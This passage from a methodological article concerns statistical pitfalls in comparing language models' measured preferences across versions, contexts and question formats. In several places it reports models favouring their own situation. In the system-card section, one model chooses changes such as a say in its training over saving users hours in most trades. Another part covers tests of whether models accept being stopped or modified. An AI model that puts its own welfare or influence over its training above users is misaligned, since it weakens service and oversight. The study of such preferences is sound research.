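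Mazeika and colleagues measured convergence in a second way. They grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU accuracy, computed the standard deviation of each outcome's utility within the group, and averaged over outcomes. This average fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.976 across models. Neighboring groups contain many of the same models, which smooths the trend, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks.

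If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared difference between two models' scores is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. A fall in that difference is therefore not independent evidence of convergence, because it must happen whenever the correlation rises. This need not hold under other normalizations. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, fits Thurstone's model with the noise fixed at 1 for every outcome. A more decisive model then has more widely spread scores, so the differences between models could grow even while their rankings became more alike.

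Less noise in larger models' scores could also explain part of the convergence. Random error lowers the correlation between two sets of scores, and small models have less reliable scores. In the tests by Mazeika and colleagues, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation 0.76). Two small models might share the large models' preferences and still correlate weakly because each answers erratically. To separate these explanations, a study would need to measure each model's utilities twice and correlate the two sets of results for the same model.

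The largest models might also agree mostly on preferences that nobody disputes. The 500 outcomes include an asteroid impact and a 10% fall in global poverty, and any model that understands both will rank them the same way. Lists with several quantities of the same good add more such pairs, because saving 100 people is obviously better than saving 10.

A separate analysis suggests that models also agree on contested questions. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 150 US policy proposals for language models and for more than 30 political figures and party averages that Llama 3.3 70B simulated. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these utility profiles vary most. This normally starts by subtracting the average profile, which removes whatever all the profiles share. One left-to-right direction accounted for 74% of the variation, and most of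 the language models were close together on it. Since the politicians disagree about these proposals, preferences that everybody shares can't explain the cluster. The politicians' positions are less certain because they come from one model's simulation.

Models often give similar answers outside preference tests too. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured exact matches between the answers of 105 language models and found convergence across model families. It also describes a reexamination of earlier evidence based on a different measure of similarity, in which 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers were similar enough to count as matches. Some convergence remained after allowing for this. Utility correlations also need an allowance for baseline similarity.

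Comparing models also requires caution because forced-choice prompts describe an outcome without specifying the rest of the world, so each model supplies its own assumptions. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign "cancer has been cured" a low utility because it is no longer news. They therefore describe utilities from different models as "not perfectly comparable", though they found little distortion in practice. Newer training data can change these assumptions between versions, so an outcome could drop in rank because it has since happened.

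### Level, spread and shape

Psychologists encountered these problems when comparing personality profiles, which list one person's scores on many traits. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, warned that reducing a profile to an index loses information and that different scales generally don't have comparable units. They also argued that similarity is meaningful only on specified dimensions. For language models, the dimensions are the outcomes on the list, so a correlation of 0.9 over gifts and disasters doesn't imply a correlation of 0.9 over policies.

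Cronbach and Gleser divided a profile into three parts, which *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, defines as follows:

- Level (they called it elevation) is the mean of all the scores.
- Spread, or scatter, is the size of the scores' deviations from that mean. It is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations.
- Shape is what remains after equalizing level and spread, namely which scores are high and which are low, and by how much relative to the others.

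*Person-Target Profiling* points out that Pearson's correlation depends only on a profile's shape. In psychology, this can hide important differences. If one patient has mild symptoms and another has the same symptoms three times as severely, their profiles correlate perfectly. Cronbach and Gleser proposed a measure called D, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding scores, which is also sensitive to level and spread.

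D is unsuitable for comparing utility scores from two model versions because shifting or rescaling either set changes it. An analyst can therefore compare only their shape, and rank correlations use only the order of the scores.

The preferences that all models share are part of a profile's shape, so focusing on shape doesn't remove them. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) addresses the equivalent problem in people. Most people describe themselves as more friendly than cruel, so two strangers' profiles usually correlate positively. Furr distinguishes *normativeness*, which is resemblance to the average person, from *distinctive* similarity, which is the extent to which two people differ from the average in the same ways. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* warns that profiles are easy to misinterpret unless researchers separate these two components.

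### Subtracting the average model

To measure distinctive similarity, the analyst subtracts the average model's profile from each version's profile and correlates the differences. The table shows an invented example with five outcomes.

| Outcome | Average of other models | Old version | New version | Old minus average | New minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for malaria | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
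| A carbon tax | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| AIs may own property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cut in income tax | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A war | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The old and new versions' scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.8 and a Spearman's rho of 0.6. After subtracting each outcome's average score across models, the correlation is −1. All the models, including these two versions, score malaria and war similarly. On the only two outcomes where the versions differ from the average, one scores above it and the other below.

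Subtraction requires a common unit. If the new version's scores happened to be twice as large, subtracting the average would leave a second copy of the shared profile behind, and the two versions would look more normal than they are in one case and less in the other. Giving every model's scores a standard deviation of 1 is one remedy, but it assumes that all the models have equally spread utilities. A partial correlation avoids this assumption. If r_on is the correlation between the old and new versions, and r_oa and r_na are their correlations with the average profile,

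r_partial = (r_on − r_oa·r_na) / √[(1 − r_oa²)(1 − r_na²)]

Shifting or rescaling any of the three profiles leaves the partial correlation unchanged. In the example, r_oa and r_na are both √0.9 (about 0.95), so the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.9)/0.1, again −1.

The average should come from many models and should leave out the two versions under comparison. An average of only those two would force their deviations to be exact opposites. Even with both left out, subtracting the same average from each version puts that average's quirks into both deviations and makes them look alike. If all the models differ from a common core independently and to the same extent, subtracting an average of k models gives two unrelated models a correlation of about 1/(k + 1), which is 0.25 for three models and 0.05 for twenty.

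When the two versions are both close to the average, subtracting it also removes most of the signal, and what remains may be largely noise. A low distinctive correlation is then weak evidence of change.

### A baseline and a ceiling

Cronbach and Gleser recommended interpreting any index of similarity as relative rather than absolute. For model versions, the simplest way to do this is to correlate the old version with unrelated models as well as with its successor. If the old version correlates at 0.95 with its successor and at 0.94 with models from other developers, the successor has kept little that is specific to the old version. The unrelated models should be about as capable as the successor, because similarity rises with capability.

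Mazeika and colleagues used a different baseline for their robustness checks. They generated random utilities and showed that these didn't correlate with a model's real ones. That rules out the possibility that any two lists would correlate highly, but it is too low a standard for comparing versions, because even a model with quite different values would correlate much more strongly than random utilities do.

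One of their other experiments shows how much the baseline matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens. In held-out comparisons, the trained model chose the same option as the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time. The original model already did so 73.2% of the time, so comparing the result with the 50% expected by chance would overstate the effect of training.

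Political opponents known to disagree provide another useful reference point. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various US politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. The correlation between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13, which is low but still positive.

The highest correlation an analyst can expect is the one between two measurements of the same version. Each measurement should use fresh replies and a fresh selection of pairs, since these are among the sources of error in a comparison of versions. If the retest correlations are R_old and R_new and the errors are independent, two versions with identical values will correlate at about

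√(R_old · R_new)

If two model versions have retest correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, measurement noise would limit the correlation between them to about 0.94 even if their values were identical. An observed correlation of 0.92 would therefore suggest that their values differ little. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, mean utilities measured at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. If other models' scores are as reliable, noise won't explain a correlation as low as 0.92 between versions.

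Suppose the ceiling is 0.99, and the old version's correlation is 0.90 with unrelated models and 0.95 with its successor. The successor is then roughly halfway between an unrelated model and an exact copy. The gap between 0.90 and 0.95 could come from sampling error, including the choice of outcomes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a method that would suit testing this. It draws 1,000 resamples of the items and uses the same resample for every model each time, so that differences between models can't come from different items.

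### When the answer options change the correlation

The options a prompt allows can change a rank correlation as much as a change in values could. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) showed this by comparing two rankings of sixteen values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from the same model. The first ranking, of stated preferences, came from asking the model which of two abstract values it considered more important. The second, of revealed preferences, came from the model's choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against one another.

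Mahajan and colleagues ranked the stated values by the share of comparisons each won. They ranked the revealed values by Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with each win and falls with each loss. Because the two measures have different units, they converted both to ranks from 1 to 16 and used Spearman's rho to measure how well the rankings matched.

Mahajan and colleagues ran the test on 24 models under three protocols. In a forced choice, the model had to pick a side. In an expanded choice, it could also reply that the two were equal or that it depended, and they left these replies out of the rankings.

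| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Result | Correlation of ρ with model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher for most models | 0.58 |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, rho rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the stated questions allowed neutral answers. With only sixteen values, two unrelated rankings give a rho with a standard deviation of 0.26, so 0.2 is consistent with no relationship, but 0.7 is not. The protocol also affects broader conclusions. In the last column, which covers the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better-matched rankings only under the second protocol.

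Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of weak preferences. A model forced to choose between two values it considers equal answers arbitrarily, which adds noise to the ranking. But neutral replies made up between 48% and 100% of the stated answers, depending on the model. When both sets of questions allowed neutral replies, some models had so few decisive answers left that their rankings meant little. Mistral's 8B models gave neutral replies in nearly all the dilemmas.

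This is a problem for comparing versions because retraining can make a model more or less likely to choose decisively. If an old version answers 90% of the questions decisively and its successor answers 40%, their rankings come from different sets of pairs, and rho may be low even if they agree wherever both answer decisively. Reporting each version's share of neutral replies would reveal the difference. An analyst could also recompute the correlation using only the pairs that both versions answered decisively, though this favors agreement by excluding preferences that one version has lost.

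### Elo scores on the CAIS dashboard

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* published rankings of prominent people, companies and countries by several leading models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model chose between two names at a time, in both orders, and gave a brief reason before its choice. The questions about people included which of the two the model trusted more to do the right thing and which it cared about more.

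The data files have names beginning with "exchange_rates", but they don't contain exchange rates, because the questions involve no quantities. What the files contain are ranks and Bradley–Terry scores, converted to the Elo scale by

Elo = 1500 + 400 · strength / ln(10)

On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 becomes 174 points. The conversion applies the same shift and rescaling to every model, so it doesn't put different models' utilities on a common scale.

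Suppose one model picks person X over person Y in 73% of its replies and another does so in 88%. The Elo gaps are 174 and 347 points. These gaps can be compared as measures of how often each model picks X, but they don't establish that the second model values X more strongly relative to Y. By Helzner's result, it may only choose more consistently. The ranks are the same under either explanation, so they can be compared between models, provided the models answered the same question about the same names.

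Position bias can also compress Elo gaps. The Center for AI Safety asked each question only once in each order, so a model that favors whichever name comes first will choose each name once in many pairs, which pulls the scores together. If a later version lacked this bias, its Elo gaps would widen even if its order of preference stayed the same. A name that wins every comparison ranks first but has no finite maximum-likelihood score, so its lead in points depends on how the software assigns it one.

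Ratios of Elo gaps remain comparable between models because they cancel any shift and scale, including Elo's 1500 and its factor of 400/ln(10). If the gap between X and Y is twice the gap between two other people for one model and three times that gap for another model, a uniform difference in consistency can't explain why the ratios differ.

The people rankings also cover Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each question, an analyst could therefore test whether the ranks from Anthropic's two models correlate more strongly with each other than with those from GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The files include confidence intervals, which matter because two replies per pair leave many neighboring ranks uncertain.

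## How much the statistics vary within one model

A single model version's ranking of outcomes and its ratios both change with the setting of the question, such as whether the model is writing a news article or a Reddit post when it has to choose. If two versions differ no more than a single version does across settings, the difference is weak evidence that retraining changed the model's values.

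### The same choices in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues measured this variation in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices in five *deployment contexts*, meaning the task it was carrying out. In four of them, the researchers told the model before the question that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog (vlog), and told it after the options to reason in that format. The fifth context was neutral and had no such task. The researchers never asked the model to play a character with different values.

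The 50 outcomes covered money gained or owed, human lives in seven regions, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events. They make only 1,225 pairs, so the researchers could ask about every pair in all five contexts. In each context, each model answered each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

They then fitted Thurstone's model separately to each context, setting the utility of "no change from the current state" to zero each time. This keeps the zero point from moving with the average, but it doesn't give the contexts a common unit.

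### How far the rankings moved

The rankings of all 50 outcomes hardly changed. Spearman's rho between two contexts averaged 0.96. But outcomes can still move a lot within domains when the correlation is this high, as in the earlier fifty-outcome example.

Trhlik and colleagues resampled the choices to test whether each outcome's rank differed between two contexts by more than sampling error. It did in 22% of comparisons, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. The 61% is higher partly because each outcome was compared ten times. On average, an outcome moved 2.5 places.

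Claude had the highest share of significant changes across contexts (33%), and Llama 8B had the lowest (12%). But their outcomes moved almost equally far on average, by 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama 8B. Claude's changes were easier to detect, probably because its choices were more consistent. A count of significant changes is therefore a poor way to compare how much two versions vary.

| Domain | Outcomes | Average ρ between contexts | Lowest ρ for any model and pair of contexts |
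|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 14 | 0.88 | 0.42 (Qwen) |
| Money | 11 | 0.94 | 0.60 (Claude) |
| Animals | 9 | 0.92 | 0.70 (Claude) |
| Power of AI systems | 6 | 0.96 | 0.77 (Llama 8B) |
| World events | 6 | 0.96 | 0.89 (Qwen and Mistral) |
| Model's own survival | 4 | 0.94 | 0.40 (Mistral) |

The lowest correlation, 0.40, covers only four outcomes, so a single outcome moving past two others is enough to produce it. Qwen's 0.42 for human life is stronger evidence of instability because it covers 14 outcomes. Claude's low correlation for money came from the Reddit context, where debts ranked higher than elsewhere.

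Some of these changes would alter a headline finding. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a vlog script, and in none in the other three contexts. An analyst who tested one version with essays and its successor with the neutral prompt could report a large change in values that came entirely from the prompts.

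### How far the ratios moved

For every pair of outcomes A and B, Trhlik and colleagues computed |μ(A)/μ(B)| in each of five contexts, where μ is the fitted utility, and divided the largest value by the smallest. The median across outcome pairs was 2.47. The table also gives the typical factor between two contexts, which is the geometric mean over all ten pairs of contexts.

| Model | Largest ÷ smallest, median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Typical factor between two contexts, median |
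|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 5.40 | 20.75 | 29.05 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 3.09 | 5.40 | 10.06 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 | 4.07 | 21.64 | 45.70 | 1.52 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 10.90 | 36.73 | 155.50 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 7.74 | 25.41 | 75.76 | 1.85 |
| Overall | 2.47 | 5.45 | 22.07 | 38.43 | 1.55 |

The largest-to-smallest ratio of 2.47 and the typical factor of 1.55 between two contexts describe nearly the same amount of variation. The largest-to-smallest ratio grows with the number of contexts, because each new context is another chance of an extreme value. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, a typical factor of 1.55 implies a largest-to-smallest ratio of about 2.5 over five contexts, 3.3 over ten and 4.3 over twenty. For comparing one number from each version, 1.55 is therefore the better yardstick, because a real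 twofold change would look ordinary against 2.47.

Sampling error raises both figures. With a random error of about 30% in each ratio, the largest of five would typically be twice the smallest even if context had no effect. The researchers tested the rank changes against sampling error but reported no similar test for the changes in ratios. Each outcome appeared in 980 choices per context, so the error is probably small for most outcomes but large for those with utilities close to zero.

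The amount of variation also depends on how the model answers. When Qwen gave only the label of its choice, without reasoning, its median largest-to-smallest ratio was 1.36 instead of 2.33. A baseline measured with one answer format therefore doesn't apply to a comparison that uses another.

### What these ratios measure

Trhlik and colleagues call |μ(A)/μ(B)| an exchange rate, but it involves no quantities. Because "no change" has a utility of zero, it is the absolute value of a difference ratio with "no change" as the starting point of both differences:

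|u(A) − u(no change)| / |u(B) − u(no change)|

Shift and scale cancel, so different units in different contexts can't explain the variation. But the ratio compares utilities, not amounts of money. When the researchers compared lives with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median. Their conclusion that the monetary value of a life can nearly double between contexts follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. With the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues used, the value would change far more. If receiving $1 is worth no more than "no change", a life worth $1 million in one context would be worth 10^(6 × 1.89) dollars, or about $220 billion, in a context where its utility is 1.89 times as high.

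Because the measure uses absolute values, it misses changes of sign. If A has a utility of 0.5 in one context and −0.5 in another while B stays at 1, the measure is 0.5 in both, even though the model prefers A to the status quo in the first context and prefers the status quo in the second.

Outcomes close to the status quo, such as owing someone $1, probably cause much of the long tail. If the utility of owing $1 moves from −0.01 to −0.1, every ratio that includes it changes tenfold.

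A change in the value a model gives the status quo affects all the ratios at once. Suppose A and B are 2 and 1 above "no change", which gives a ratio of 2. If only "no change" rises, by 0.9, the distances become 1.1 and 0.1, and the ratio jumps to 11. Mistral gave the status quo a very low value in the Reddit context, which may explain part of its variation. Comparisons between versions would be steadier if they used a reference pair such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a nuclear war, which are far apart in any context.

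### Wording, temperature and question format

In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. Context affected the rankings more than small changes of wording did. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts, 8.9% of the countries' ranks changed significantly, compared with 35.6% for a change of context. The rankings under the two wordings had an average rho of 0.985.

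Temperature had a similarly small effect. The researchers compared rankings at the usual temperature of 1.0 with rankings at five lower settings. Average rho was at least 0.976, and countries moved by about half a place or less.

Larger changes in wording may still matter. The new prompts said "composing a reddit post" instead of "writing" one, which is a much smaller change than replacing "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal aliens". The tests covered ranks of countries, and difference ratios may be less stable than ranks.

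The format of the question can matter more than either. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five formats to question eight models about 15 outcomes that affect AI systems, such as shutdown, memory loss and human oversight. In one format the model made a forced choice, and in another it predicted its own choice. In two more, the stakes of an outcome rose step by step until the model stopped collecting points. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate directly.

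Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, and Hung divided the variation in their scores by source. Of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, noise alone made an average of 27.8% appear to depend on the format. Forced choices agreed almost perfectly with the models' predictions of their own choices (correlation 0.99) but not with either step-by-step format (0.01 and −0.29).

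Models differed reliably across formats in their attitude to human oversight, but showed no stable differences in their attitude to the deletion of a model's weights. Hung estimated that going from five repeats to ten would raise the reliability of a model's profile only from 0.35 to 0.38, while going from five formats to ten would raise it to 0.52.

Some measures vary less. *GYROval* (2026) infers cultural values from choices in described scenarios. The models it tested made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90% to 97% of cases, and temperature had a negligible effect. Because variation differs between tests, an analyst needs to measure the within-version variation of the test in use and can't borrow a figure from another study.

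### A procedure for comparing two versions

Versions may still be comparable when the statistics vary widely between contexts, because a context may affect both versions in the same way. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating the dilemmas into English changed the models' value profiles considerably, but Claude Opus and Claude Haiku stayed in the same order. The analyst should therefore compare the versions within each context before averaging.

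1. Give both versions the same outcomes, pairs, wording, answer format and contexts. Include several contexts, and more than one format if the conclusion is meant to be general.
2. Run the whole test at least twice on each version. The two runs of one version differ only by chance, so they show how much apparent change is noise.
3. Test both versions in the same period and through the same channel. A provider can update a model without changing its name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) recommends repeating part of an old test before comparing it with new data. In its own repeats, Claude models gave the same answers 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, but a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. It also found that Anthropic's command-line program added 17,766 characters of instructions to each question by default, so direct calls to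 the model are better.
4. Compute the statistic for each version in each context, and take the change from old to new within each context.
5. Compare the average change with the variation between repeated runs and with the variation between contexts.
6. Check that the test can detect a change that is certainly there. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) did this by reversing the ethical content of medical cases, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment. Models' decisions then changed far more often than they did on a plain repeat, while paraphrasing had almost no effect.

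**Example.** The table gives one difference ratio for an old version and two possible successors.

| Context | Old version | Successor 1 | Change | Successor 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.0 | 1.3 | ×1.30 | 2.0 | ×2.00 |
| News | 1.2 | 1.5 | ×1.25 | 1.0 | ×0.83 |
| Reddit | 2.0 | 2.7 | ×1.35 | 1.6 | ×0.80 |
| School | 1.1 | 1.5 | ×1.36 | 1.9 | ×1.73 |
| Vlog | 1.5 | 1.9 | ×1.27 | 2.6 | ×1.73 |

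Both successors' ratios rose by a factor of about 1.3 on average (averaging the logarithms). Successor 1's ratio rose by nearly the same factor in every context, and the 95% interval for its average change is 1.2 to 1.4. That is good evidence of a change, though it is smaller than the factor of 1.4 by which the old version's own ratio typically differs between two contexts. Successor 2's ratio rose in three contexts and fell in two. The interval for its average change is 0.8 to 2.3, so its average may not have changed at all, but its response to context did. An analyst who compared only the averages with the old version's variation between contexts might dismiss both changes.

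These intervals treat the five contexts as a random sample of possible ones. Researchers usually pick contexts by hand, so a result for news articles and vlogs may not extend to, say, legal advice.

### How large a change could the test have missed?

Successor 2's result isn't evidence that the ratio stayed the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models compressed to run more cheaply. A test may find no difference simply because it had too few questions to detect one. To claim that two models are equivalent, an analyst has to state in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller.

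In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) worked out how to report such limits for changes in a model's behavior. His scores are percentages of answers that another language model, the classifier, labels as aligned, rather than utilities. One set of questions tests whether a model turns down resources it doesn't need, another whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third whether it refuses harmful requests. *Drift* is the change in that percentage. Percentages need no linking, although they can also change because a model has become more consistent. The error analysis applies equally to ratios and ranks.

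Kaplan tested Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with copies he had fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Every model answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

He then divided the noise in six comparisons between models into three parts:

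| Source of noise | Share of the variability |
|---|---|
| The classifier's inconsistency | 2% to 16% |
| The models' own randomness | 73% to 96% |
| Real differences in drift from question to question | 0% to 25% |

A better classifier would therefore have improved precision very little. Forced-choice tests don't need one, so they have only the other two sources of variance. Kaplan recommends adding questions, which must be new ones and not paraphrases of existing ones. Each of his 30 questions came in six paraphrases, and because answers to paraphrases are correlated, the variance was up to three times what 180 independent questions would have given. He resampled whole questions to account for this.

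The smallest drift that a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% detection rate). On self-interest, that was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. Detecting a drift half as large requires four times as many questions.

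When a test finds no clear change, Kaplan reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The interval is 90% because the analyst tests for a rise and for a fall separately, each at the 5% level. Two of his comparisons with a model trained only on correct advice illustrate the difference it makes:

| Fine-tuned model | Drift in points | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
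|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful advice | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

Both intervals include zero, but only the one in the upper row excludes a drift of 5 points. That result applies only to the setting Kaplan tested. With reasoning switched off, the same model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the model trained on correct advice. A tight bound on drift in one setting therefore doesn't rule out a large change in another, which is another reason to test versions in several settings.

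For a ratio, the bound is a multiplicative factor. The 90% interval for Successor 2's average change runs from 0.87 to 2.0, so the bound is 2.0. The ratio could therefore have doubled without the test establishing any change. If the reference difference might be zero, there is no finite bound, just as a Fieller interval may be unbounded.

The analyst should choose the acceptable margin before collecting data. Kaplan's reference margin of 5 points came from his planning, but he acknowledges that he hadn't formally fixed it before measuring. It is better to base the margin on the smallest change in a ratio that would reverse a decision the developer cares about, for example, than on the variation between contexts. If the margin were based on that variation, larger changes would count as negligible for a model whose answers depend heavily on context than for a stable one.

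## Task preferences and trade-offs across successive Claude models

Anthropic has measured the preferences of successive Claude models and published the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with its models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included a section on task preferences, and the cards from April to September 2026 form a series. The cards in this series report correlations between a model's preference for a task and the task's attributes, and the rate at which a model chooses one option over another. Neither kind of statistic needs linking, but Anthropic changed the method several times, so only a few of the numbers are comparable across cards.

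### A tournament of tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, used 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 were based on what people ask Claude to do, such as coding and writing. The other 430 included harmful requests and open-ended tasks that let the model choose the topic.

The researchers offered each model two tasks at a time and asked it to complete the one it preferred. They ran this as a 50-round Swiss tournament, which usually pairs entrants with similar records, and gave each task an Elo score. If the model saw each pairing once, it made 90,000 comparisons, or 1.4% of all possible pairs. A language model also rated every task on seven attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty and agency. The researchers then correlated the Elo scores with these ratings.

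Such a correlation does not change when scores are shifted or rescaled, so versions can be compared without putting their scores on a common scale, as long as the tasks and the judge's ratings are the same for every model.

Choice consistency still has a small effect on the correlation between task scores and difficulty, because noise in the scores weakens it. After 50 close comparisons, a task's Bradley–Terry score has a standard error of about 0.28. If a model's true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.50 with difficulty, the observed correlation would be about 0.44. If the model became twice as consistent without any change in its values, the standard deviation of its true scores would rise to 1 and the observed correlation to about 0.48.

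Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the models' preferences best. Mythos Preview's scores had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and it was the only model whose preferences had a significant positive correlation with agency. The correlation with difficulty seemed to rise with capability. Less noise in more capable models' scores could explain a little of the rise, but it would also strengthen the correlations with other attributes.

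The researchers also correlated Elo scores with readings from probes that detect internal representations of emotion concepts just before a model begins its reply. Preferred tasks went with higher arousal in all four models they examined (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but not reliably with more positive emotion (−0.14 to 0.22).

### From correlations to slopes

A model that seems to prefer difficult tasks may actually be drawn to their novelty or complexity. In this set of tasks, difficulty correlated with novelty at 0.76 and with complexity at 0.83, so a model that liked novel tasks would also seem to like hard ones. When the researchers reduced a popular task, inventing a language, to writing a simple vocabulary list, Mythos Preview liked it much less. It liked inventing new kinds of music or mathematics as much as inventing languages, which suggests that the subject mattered little.

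Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a more direct test. Researchers rewrote each of 50 tasks to vary a single attribute while keeping the rest the same, then measured how often each variant won against a fixed set of reference tasks. The *preference slope* is the average change in this win rate for each extra point of the attribute.

Slopes are better evidence than correlations of what causes a preference, but they are more sensitive to how consistently a model chooses. Suppose an extra point of difficulty adds 0.2 to a task's utility. Its win rate against a task that was previously its equal then rises from 50% to 55%. For a model with the same preferences that chooses twice as consistently, the slope would be 0.4 and the win rate would rise to 60%. Dividing one slope by another from the same model, such as the slope for difficulty by the slope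 for harm, would remove most of this effect.

The researchers also plotted the win rate at each level of an attribute. The level at which a curve peaks is less sensitive to consistency, because steadier choices change the win rates but not which variant of a task wins most often. (For an average over 50 tasks, this is only roughly true.)

The table combines results from several cards, including the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Generativity means inventing something rather than retrieving information, and outcome agency means freedom to decide the result.

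| Model | Difficulty | Generativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Strong preference for hard tasks | Preference rises throughout | Positive correlation |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Prefers the easiest variants to the hardest | Weakest preference up to then | Weakest preference up to then |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Most positive slope, just above Mythos Preview | Preference rises throughout | Clear preference for outcome agency |
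| Sonnet 5 (June) | Prefers a middle level | Prefers a middle level | Prefers a middle level |
| Opus 5 (July) | No clear preference between easiest and hardest | Preference rises throughout | Clear preference for outcome agency |

Anthropic charts the sizes of the slopes, with 95% intervals from resampling the sets of rewritten tasks, and describes them in words in the text. The differences in direction are the most informative, because a change in consistency can't turn a liking for hard tasks into a dislike.

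The preference for difficulty changed little in the Mythos line, where Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have almost the same slope. The Opus line went from some aversion to difficulty in Opus 4.7 to a stronger aversion in Opus 4.8 and then to neutrality in Opus 5. Putting the models in order of release mixes the two lines, so the preference seems to fall, rise and fall again. An analyst who treated Opus 4.8 as the successor to Mythos Preview would report a reversal of values that isn't present within either line.

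Every model was strongly averse to harmful tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Sonnet 5 reports that Sonnet 5's aversion was slightly weaker than that of other recent models. Sonnet 5 also had the most positive slopes for benefit and high stakes, and unlike earlier models, it didn't avoid tasks that came with insults.

### Choosing between its own welfare and its users

The second kind of measurement tests how much a model would give up to improve its own situation. In interviews, Mythos Preview had suggested changes it would like Anthropic to make, such as giving it a say in its training. The researchers turned each suggestion into a scenario and asked models to choose between that scenario and one in which Claude is helpful or avoids harm. At the lowest of three levels of stakes, being helpful meant saving a user several hours, and avoiding harm meant, for example, refusing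 to write an insulting message.

Mythos Preview chose the change to its own situation over minor helpfulness in 83% of trades, compared with 80% for Opus 4.6 and 45% for Sonnet 4.6. It chose the change over avoiding a minor harm in only 12% of trades, and the rates across models ranged from 8% to 20%. Because the list of changes came from Mythos Preview's suggestions, it may have suited that model better than the others.

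A choice rate is raw data rather than a fitted utility, so it has no arbitrary zero point or unit and needs no linking. But like a fitted utility gap, it mixes how strongly a model prefers an option with how consistently it chooses.

Anthropic also measured consistency by asking each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders and counting how often the answer differed from the model's usual one. This *flip rate* was 8% for Mythos Preview and below 24% for every model. If every choice a model made had a flip rate of 8%, the log-odds would have a magnitude of 2.4, compared with 1.2 at 24%, so differences in consistency within this range could double the log-odds. But a low flip rate doesn't prove that noise is low, since a model with stronger preferences would also flip less.

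### Which rates moved

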